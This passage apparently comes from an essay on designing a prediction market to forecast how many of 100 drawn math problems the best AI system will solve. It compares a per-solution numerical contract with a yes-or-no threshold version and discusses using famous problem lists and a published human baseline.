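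A numerical market could use the draft's test without the threshold. Traders would predict how many of the 100 drawn problems the best system will solve. A share could pay one cent per solution, so a price of 17 cents would mean that traders expect about 17 solutions. If the judges wrongly rejected one solution, the holder of a share would lose one cent. In the yes-or-no version, the same mistake could lower the count from 20 to 19 and cost the holder of a yes share a dollar.

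A numerical question could also use existing lists of problems. *Q* (2026), a discussion of whether AI has accelerated discovery, suggests tracking how quickly people and AI solve problems from well-known collections, such as Hilbert's, Smale's and Ben Green's 100 open problems, though it calls this a crude metric. Nobody could accuse the market's author of choosing those problems to suit one side, but the collections are small and famous, so laboratories will probably spend far more on them than on typical problems.

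Readers can't tell from the forecast alone whether AI has surpassed people. If the auditors publish the historical baseline next to it, readers can compare, for example, a forecast of 17 with a human figure of 10, and decide how large a lead counts as "superhuman". For this test, the numerical version is the better market unless the platform offers only yes-or-no contracts. The numerical version would need a small change to its fallback procedure so that each judge estimates a number of solutions instead of a probability.
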